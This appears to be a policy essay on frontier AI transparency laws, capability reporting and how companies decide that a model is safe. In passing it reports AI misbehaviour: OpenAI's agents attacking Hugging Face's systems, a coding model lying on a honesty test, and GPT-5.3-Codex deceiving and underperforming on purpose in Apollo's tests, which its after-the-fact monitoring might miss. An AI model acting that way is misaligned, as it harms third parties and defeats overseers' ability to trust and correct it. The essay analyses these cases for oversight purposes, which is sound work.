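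Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls its audit requirement a first for an American state AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

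An auditor in Illinois will check whether the company has a framework covering all ten topics, follows it and publishes what it should. A company that faithfully applies weak thresholds would probably pass, so compliance doesn't establish safety. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so the audits could grow lenient, as San Diego's restaurant grades did. Still, an auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which a reader of the system card might never learn.

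Illinois doesn't require a framework until January 2028, but its law sets no such delay for the reports on new models. For a year, then, a large developer may have to give Illinois a summary of assessments under a framework that the state doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble, because the same companies already need a framework for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

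The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and its strictest duties for these models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies by some other means, and the European AI Office, which supervises these models, may send it more requests for information.

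Signatories to the code must assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Kodama and Chen report that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview lasted only 24 hours, though it came before internal use rather than release.

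Most of this information goes to officials. Signatories must give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials should therefore know more about a model than Californian officials do, although the public has a firmer right to information in California. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could also face a European fine of $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

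### "Trust but verify" and the missing check

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The state trusts companies to decide how to manage the risks, because they have most of the expertise and the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. It can verify what they tell it through incident reports, employees who come forward, and the attorney general's power to sue.

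Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". Nobody regularly checks whether a company has followed its framework, so enforcement has to begin with a news story, a tip from an employee or a suspicion in the attorney general's office. Even supporters had modest expectations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

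This is a serious weakness because the breaches that matter most are hard to see from outside. Anyone can notice that a company released a model without a report, but it takes access to the company's records to find out that it ran a required test badly or left a bad result out of a summary. Illinois's auditors will have those records, while outsiders in California depend on an employee speaking up.

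The main defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence about the risks of AI so that later laws can be better. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe a dilemma for legislators. If they regulate too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and accepts that California will need more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

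The report's contributors have different kinds of experience with the subject, and some now have a stake in it. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the METR guide, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who sat on the advisory group, now works at OpenAI.

The Carnegie argument is a good answer to the complaint that SB 53 is modest, but a weaker one to the complaint about verification, because unchecked evidence is a poor basis for the next law. If companies leave out their worst results, legislators will underestimate the risks.

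The first year was not encouraging. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether any incident in that time met the law's reporting threshold, even an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to talk about them. The Office of Emergency Services may have learned more from its confidential files, but nobody outside the government can tell.

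SB 53 does have one way to adapt. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definitions would change only if the legislature acted on that advice.

### Changes under way

California has begun moving beyond disclosure. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the governor, facing alarm about rogue AI incidents, had revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. His executive order asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. It also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems,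 and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom has come close to the position on shutdowns that he rejected in SB 1047.

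Bills followed on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a supporter of the bills, notes that AB 1 lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so the definition would also cover rich companies with little revenue. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

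AB 1 would also place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. This addresses the criticism of SB 53 more directly than the Illinois audit does, since the company wouldn't choose its own evaluators and the checks wouldn't wait until the end of the year. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, or to disclose information about an incident. The bill would mostly add powers for officials. The public would benefit mainly if the new oversight made the published documents more accurate.

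According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), state senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require developers to publish a new monthly report on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Someone independent would verify the report. A sudden shift towards research could be an early sign to outsiders that a company was speeding up, long before it released a model. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power used for frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate that research.

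SB 27 is the more contentious of the two bills. Mowshowitz expects good objections to its main provisions and says he wouldn't have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. None of the three bills is law yet, and White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

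Federal law could supersede all of these state laws. The three states already allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, a company could follow an approved federal rule instead of the state's incident-reporting requirement. In Illinois, a federal rule could replace the whole law, but only if it also required independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

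The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would set up a federal framework and, for three years after it became law, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, and the next Congress starts on 3 January. Newsweek reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. It might also override the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, depending on how courts interpret "development".

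## Disclosing what the models can do

The American laws require large developers to summarise their tests of each new model but let them decide how much detail to give. Suppose a company announces that its model scored 40% on a test of laboratory biology. That result is worrying if human experts score 30%, but probably not if they score 90%. A reader would also want to know whether the model could search the web and whether it lost marks by refusing questions it could have answered. The phrase "below threshold" is even less informative, because it could describe a model that failed every test or one that only just missed the threshold.

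### What a capability report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, which they developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Much of it would suit tests of hacking or AI research just as well. The standard runs to 28 criteria, but an outsider could get a long way with seven details:

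| Detail | What readers may get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The tasks, with an example and the form of answer | They can't tell recalling a fact from planning an experiment |
| Number of attempts | They may take a few failures as proof that the model can't do something |
| Effort made to draw out the ability | They may blame the model for the testers' poor instructions |
| Tools allowed | They may not realise that a model with a web browser or code editor could do better |
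| Whether safeguards were on | They may mistake refusal for ignorance |
| Human comparison | They can't tell whether a score is high |
| Version tested | They may assume that the results describe the model on sale |

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Testers may rewrite the instructions, let the model think for longer, give it software to use, or train it further on similar tasks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques raised a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A determined attacker will use these techniques too, so a low score after an afternoon's effort means much less than the same score after two months. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for people who run automated tests, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of an evaluation. A company could publish what it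 tried at that step.

Safeguards can make a capable model look weak. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will do badly on a chemistry test however much chemistry it knows, and someone may later find a wording that gets around the refusal. Testing a version without safeguards avoids this problem, but it may also understate what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because removing them had damaged it. A company should therefore publish scores both with and without safeguards.

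The version tested matters because a company may keep training a model after testing begins. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release snapshots of a model. It stated which one it had put through four written tests and at what effort setting. *EvalCards* (2025) also proposes that companies list the languages they tested, since a claim that a model supports many languages doesn't show which ones they tested.

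Missing details have hidden important results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed of their time, with the STREAM criteria. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, and this version of the test had probably reached its ceiling. The test's designers later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is much harder, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

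Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is biased in the model's favor, because the humans took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers told that the model performs about as well as an expert would get a very different impression from readers told only that it is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

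None of the three reports included an example test question. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends giving an example with dangerous details removed, such as the name of a virus, and all three companies belong to the Forum. The reports also didn't fully describe elicitation or state concretely what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Without that statement, outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below a threshold.

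Companies could fix much of this by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues considered, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but Google's report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 that applied to any one test.

### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose a company asks its model to break into a test network 30 times, and the model fails every time. The model may still be able to do it. If its true success rate were 9.5%, it would have a 5% chance of failing all 30 times, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, then, the test rules out only success rates above about 9.5%.

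In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Whether that is low enough depends on how often people will run the model:

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes at that rate in 1,000 runs | Successes at that rate in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
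| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero in every row. If a company says only that its model "did not succeed", readers can't tell which row applies. An attacker with a few thousand dollars might run a model 10,000 times, so 30 failed attempts offer very little reassurance, and 300 don't offer much more.

A low success rate is more useful to some attackers than to others. A hacker finds out immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, and can keep trying until one does. A 1% success rate is far less useful to someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus, because it may take weeks in a laboratory to learn that the instructions were wrong. A company that reports both kinds of test should explain which kind of attacker it has in mind.

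Running more attempts doesn't fix a badly designed test. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Thirty attempts on one network are weak evidence about other networks, and 30,000 attempts with poor instructions show only that the model fails when given poor instructions. Long tasks are also expensive to repeat, and few companies will run one 30,000 times. They could instead report the bound they reached and the step at which the model usually got stuck. If the model completes nine steps out of ten, a later model will probably complete the whole task.

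Reporting this kind of uncertainty takes very little space, but of the three reports Reed and colleagues examined, only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

### How much companies disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is the latest edition of the broadest survey of what AI companies publish. Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 one-point indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

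IBM came first with 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI, Midjourney and Mistral averaged 15. IBM showed that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But it said its model cost about $10 million, far less than a frontier model, so it probably had fewer secrets to protect from rivals.

Four of the indicators concern capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and instructions that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. That is a serious gap, because a model that has already seen the answers may look cleverer than it is. Disclosure about risks was scarcer still, and only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported tests of risks at release. The table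 gives the share of available points that six of the companies earned:

| Company | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The index measures whether a fact is public, not whether it is true or reassuring, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a log of changes to its model as for publishing a test of the model's risks. The scores are also becoming dated, since they cover each company's leading model as of May 2025, before SB 53 became law. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

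Some system cards from 2025 were late or nearly empty. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. One of the card's main measures is how often Grok answered harmful requests it should have refused. This helps readers judge the safeguards, but it doesn't establish what somebody who got past them could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison published in July, found that Meta had reported expert tests for weapons risks with little detail and no numbers.

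Fuller disclosure is possible. In a November edition, the Future of Life Institute described a card that listed the hacking tools available to the model, 23 private challenges, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines.

### The gap between internal and public models

A report published at release describes a model that the company has already been using, perhaps for months. In the 2025 AI Futures Project article *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo, who leads that research group, guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. GPT-4 fits this range, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

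Recent cases are harder to summarise, because announcing a model and releasing it have become separate events. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, well short of three months, although its abilities must have appeared somewhat earlier, during training. But the public still couldn't use it four months after internal use began, as the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* pointed out.

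In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The public did not learn until two months later, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that the same model had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI had paused access to it.

The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that employees were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers,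 it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't polish its other skills. The research test is odd too, since the older Mythos Preview scored higher on it (54.8%) than Mythos 5. Both numbers are weak evidence, but together they suggest that a gap can be small on average and large in the field that matters. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, expect internal models to be furthest ahead in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which are also the fields where outsiders most need warning.

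The gap between secret and public models may grow even if companies keep to the same release timetable. If AI tools double the speed of research, a model kept secret for three months will be ahead of public models by what used to be six months of progress. Delaying a release for safety can also widen the gap. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. If a company delays a release for safety but keeps using the model to build the next one, the public gets some protection from misuse but can't see what the most advanced models can do.

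### A public board and ten thousand researchers

Kokotajlo wants companies to commit to disclosing internal capabilities, and governments to require it. Once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would keep a public board showing the best result of any internal model on each capability of interest. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to all the models still in internal use, so they could look for faults and study alignment.

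He used to think that openness was harmful because news of a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he decided that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would find out through spying anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His argument is strongest for scores, which show that something is possible but not how to do it. It is weaker for rivals without good spies, such as a smaller company deciding whether to spend another billion dollars.

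The board would be inexpensive, and the public would have learned about Mythos Preview from it in February rather than April if the tests had been hard enough. Making the tests hard enough is getting difficult. Anthropic wrote of Model 2 that the company's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A board full of scores near 100% would look the same every month while the models improved. The board would need a regular supply of harder tests, and each entry would need the same seven details as any other capability report.

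Research access would cost more than published reports but achieve more, because outsiders could run tests themselves instead of depending on a company to run the right ones and publish the results. Kokotajlo expects his measures together to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The high end seems optimistic, because many of the outsiders would look for the same things. Still, a company's own safety team can't include a specialist in every field, so outsiders could add expertise it lacks.

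Ten thousand accounts are hard to guard. A thief or a foreign agent would need only one, and a rival could use the model's answers to train its own model. The company could cut off suspicious users, as it does with customers, but they might do some harm first. For a model whose most worrying skill is hacking, it seems wiser to give access first to the people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did, than to ten thousand academics chosen at random.

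*Beware delaying public deployment* argues for going beyond research access, because sharing models with only a small group of outside partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, including a broad understanding of what AI can do. It would prefer companies to release models that could nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. It concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that publishing models helps rivals speed up their own AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest drawback. These are serious downsides to accept for the sake of public awareness. A board and wide research access would be worth trying first if they could provide even half of that awareness.

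### How far AI speeds up the company's own research

Model 2's score as a substitute researcher matters because companies use such models in their own research. Apollo Research describes a loop in which internal models help to build a better model, which then helps to build the next. If the loop is fast, a report about this spring's models may be a poor guide to this autumn's. Outsiders therefore need to know how much AI is speeding up a company's research, as well as how its latest model did on tests.

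Anthropic has disclosed that its typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*. It has also published results from a recurring test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

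None of these numbers measures the speed of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding then takes 5% of the original time, the other work still takes 60%, and the project finishes about 1.5 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster unless AI also shortened other work, such as choosing experiments or waiting for results. So Anthropic's figures are compatible with the estimate it gave in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimated that research was significantly faster but didn't yet believe it was twice as fast. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is roughly a doubling of speed.

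An estimate so close to a threshold needs good evidence, and Anthropic's earlier evidence was poor. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. That section relied partly on a staff survey, which METR concluded provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and its own past research had found that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

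METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models was very low, but based this mainly on other evidence, such as its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point.

A useful disclosure would give an estimate of the speed-up, with a range, and explain how the company arrived at it. If the company surveyed its staff, it should publish the questions, the number of people who answered and the spread of their answers. Trials in which researchers do similar tasks with and without AI would be better than a survey. Repeating the same tests, such as the one with the training code, on each new model would help outsiders see a trend without relying on anyone's impressions. The company could publish all of this while keeping the research itself secret.

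### When to disclose

Companies have usually reported on a model's capabilities when they release it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring this by law, and requiring companies to update the report whenever they substantially revise the model. Customers need the information when they start using the model, and the release date gives the company a deadline that outsiders can see. Reporting on updates has been weaker. ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* describes how Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and advertised much better scores without explaining what had changed, so some developers began calling the new version Claude 3.6 to tell the two apart.

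The bigger weakness is that a report tied to release never covers an unreleased model like Model 2. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models as well as public ones. The August edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A regular schedule also lets outsiders see when a report is overdue, even though they don't know when a company has begun using a new model.

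Reporting on fixed dates can be slow, however. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, about a month earlier. With that lag and a report every six months, a new capability would go unreported for four months on average and seven at worst. Quarterly reports would cut the average to two and a half months and the maximum to four. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators working within the companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Even quarterly reports would on average have been slower than Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

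The fastest option is to disclose as soon as a model crosses a capability threshold, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. Anthropic's policy already contains a version of this. According to hugobowne's summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company must publish a discussion if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. But the company decides what counts as significant. Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", so a company following the same rule could reasonably have published nothing about it. A threshold based on test scores would be harder to dispute, at least until models become too capable for the tests to measure.

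A quarterly report on all models in serious internal use seems the best foundation, because it would cover a model whether or not the company considers it important or decides to sell it. A short notice within days of a large jump in capability would cover the months between reports. It would need only the test scores and test conditions, and the full analysis could wait for the next report. System cards would still be necessary at release, since the model customers get often has different safeguards from the one employees have been using.

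## How a model is judged safe and what should be published about the decision

Two companies with the same test results can make different decisions. If both find that their models are skilled at hacking, one might hold its model back while the other releases its model with safeguards. To judge either decision, outsiders need to know what standard the company applied, who applied it and whether anyone objected.

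### The steps of a safety determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful guide to how a company judges whether a model is safe because it assigns each step to someone. It covers abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research that improves AI itself.

The first step is to set thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under that law without reaching either of OpenAI's levels.

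OpenAI then runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Staff put the results in an internal Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

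Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders whom senior management appoints for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate, but the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can do so without the group.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review safety decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone when they decide on safety and security. Outsiders can't tell whether the directors meet this requirement without knowing what they reviewed.

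At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether a model is safe, as with Mythos Preview. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework left approval to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

### What to publish about each step

| Step | What outsiders need | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The definition and passing scores, dated before the tests | The company moved the goalposts |
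| Tests | Results, uncertainty and any evidence against the conclusion | The tests were too weak to support the conclusion |
| Internal report | As much of it as the company can safely release | The public summary left out bad news |
| Review group | Its recommendation, any dissent and the reply | Managers overruled staff without a good reason |
| Executive decision | The name or post of the person who decided | Everyone shared responsibility, so nobody had to answer for the decision |
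| Board oversight | What the board reviewed and whether it changed anything | The board approved whatever it saw |
| Release or delay | Any exceptions to the framework, with reasons | The company waives its rules when they become expensive |
| Later changes | Every dated version of the framework, with changes marked | The company quietly dropped a promise |

OpenAI already promises some of this. For major releases, it says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may summarise or redact them. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the public whether anyone disagreed.

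Dissent is probably the hardest item to publish well. Reviewers who expect the public to read their objections may soften them, and managers may start choosing agreeable reviewers. The company could reduce both problems by leaving out names. It might report, for example, that two of nine reviewers thought the tests of autonomy were too weak, and explain why it went ahead. If every report for two years recorded no objections, journalists would have good reason to ask why.

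Exceptions are easier to publish, and outsiders have already found some that companies didn't announce clearly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes two investigated by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In one, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

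The other case concerns Google, whose framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode. After the update, it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had done more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that the updated Deep Think was already running on a new model. A short notice on the day of the update, naming the model and the evaluations that covered it, would have made this clear.

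### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High hacking capability, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

The rating rested on three tests. The new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on hacking puzzles. It scored 90% on attacking web applications, up from 87%, and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8.

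OpenAI explained that the older model had not been consistent enough for a High rating. It used the web test to measure consistency, but the card's text doesn't give the passing score. OpenAI ran 34 web challenges three times each, so the 3-point difference is about three extra successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. Here the uncertainty made OpenAI more cautious, but a company that keeps its passing scores private could set them just above whatever its model achieved.

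Under the framework, a High rating for hacking requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked some heavy users to prove their identity. Its safeguards against misalignment were more limited. It monitored employees' use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

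The Midas Project compared the card with the framework and accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its own rules required. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the dispute on 10 February, five days after the card came out.

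OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on substitute tests and expert judgement, including the advisory group's. The spokesperson also said the company was confident it had complied with the law.

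The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it describes one of the risks of a High rating as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But those words are in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, though it may seem pointless to guard against a risk that the model can't pose. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told his followers that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

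In practice, the two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI has to prove. An appendix to its framework allows the company to meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI therefore had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI reads the requirement as applying only if it found that the model had it. This matters a lot because OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy.

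The evidence in the card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks that Irregular, a security company, tested it on.

The Midas Project could make its complaint without a leak because OpenAI had published the three things the case depended on: the High rating, the rule and OpenAI's admission about monitoring. If the framework had been private, outsiders would have known only that OpenAI had released a capable model with some safeguards.

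But outsiders couldn't settle the matter, because the wording was ambiguous and they couldn't see when OpenAI had adopted its reading. The advisory group might always have understood the rule that way, in which case OpenAI had a consistent policy that it had written down badly. Or OpenAI might have adopted the reading only after GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, which would have meant changing the rule after the fact. A dated record of the group's interpretation would have shown which had happened.

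California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce SB 53, but in February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The actions he has announced since then concern a different event, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

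In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, as he announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But the suit alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so a court may still have to consider how far a company's published rules bind it.

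### A safety case that people can answer

The dispute would have been easier to follow if OpenAI had set out its reasoning as a safety case. The case for letting its employees use GPT-5.3-Codex widely might have looked like this, using only what the company published:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a long harmful plan by itself | Substitute tests and expert judgement | OpenAI had no robust test of this ability |
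| It has little tendency to deceive or sabotage | Monitoring of employees' use, and tests by Apollo Research | Apollo found some deception, and the model sometimes underperformed on purpose |
| Staff would catch it if it tried | Monitoring of employees' coding sessions | The monitoring happened after the model had acted |

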